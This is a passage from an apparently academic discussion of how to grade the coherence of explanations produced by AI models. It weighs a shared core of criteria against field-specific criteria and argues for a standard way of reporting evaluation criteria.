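A middle position is to use a small core of criteria for every task and set the remaining criteria and the pass mark separately for each one. The core could check for the three faults in their narrower form. Hospital pharmacists might also require an explanation of a drug dose to state the dosing rule and the patient's weight. Lawyers might require an explanation of a contract to quote the relevant clause and name any exception. This approach fits Toulmin's view that some features of arguments are constant and others vary. It also lets the question and the reader affect the grade, as van Fraassen's view requires.

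The main objection is that the core would exclude few poor explanations. "She keeps a parrot, so she is anaemic" would pass because it has no contradiction, circularity or undefined quantity. Many poor explanations from current models would probably pass too. In the mental-health benchmark of Xiao and colleagues, contradictions were rare, and the core does not cover the main worry, which was conclusions too strong for their evidence. Requiring enough support for each step would exclude the parrot example, but how much support is enough depends on the field.

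The core is still useful as a minimum standard. It would let evaluators reject some explanations without first agreeing on a field's standards, and let research groups compare how often each fault occurs. Evaluators would still have to apply the task's own criteria to an explanation that passes before judging it coherent.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a task. If an employee with epilepsy asks a chatbot whether a company may dismiss him, the answer has to combine medicine and employment law. Applying both sets of criteria is the safest choice, but they may conflict. For instance, the medical criteria may require a caution about uncertainty while the legal criteria require a definite conclusion. Defining tasks more narrowly reduces such conflicts but creates more standards to maintain. A developer who sets the pass mark may choose one that its own model can meet, so someone else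 should probably set it.

Shared reporting avoids most of these difficulties, because evaluators can say which criteria and weights they used without having to agree on them. Unlike a single averaged score, a report on the unexplained dose of 300 mg could show that it passed for pharmacists and failed for parents, that both groups checked for missing steps, and how well the raters in each group agreed.

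A standard form is a modest demand, but it works only if researchers use it. They still used widely differing definitions after *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* was published.
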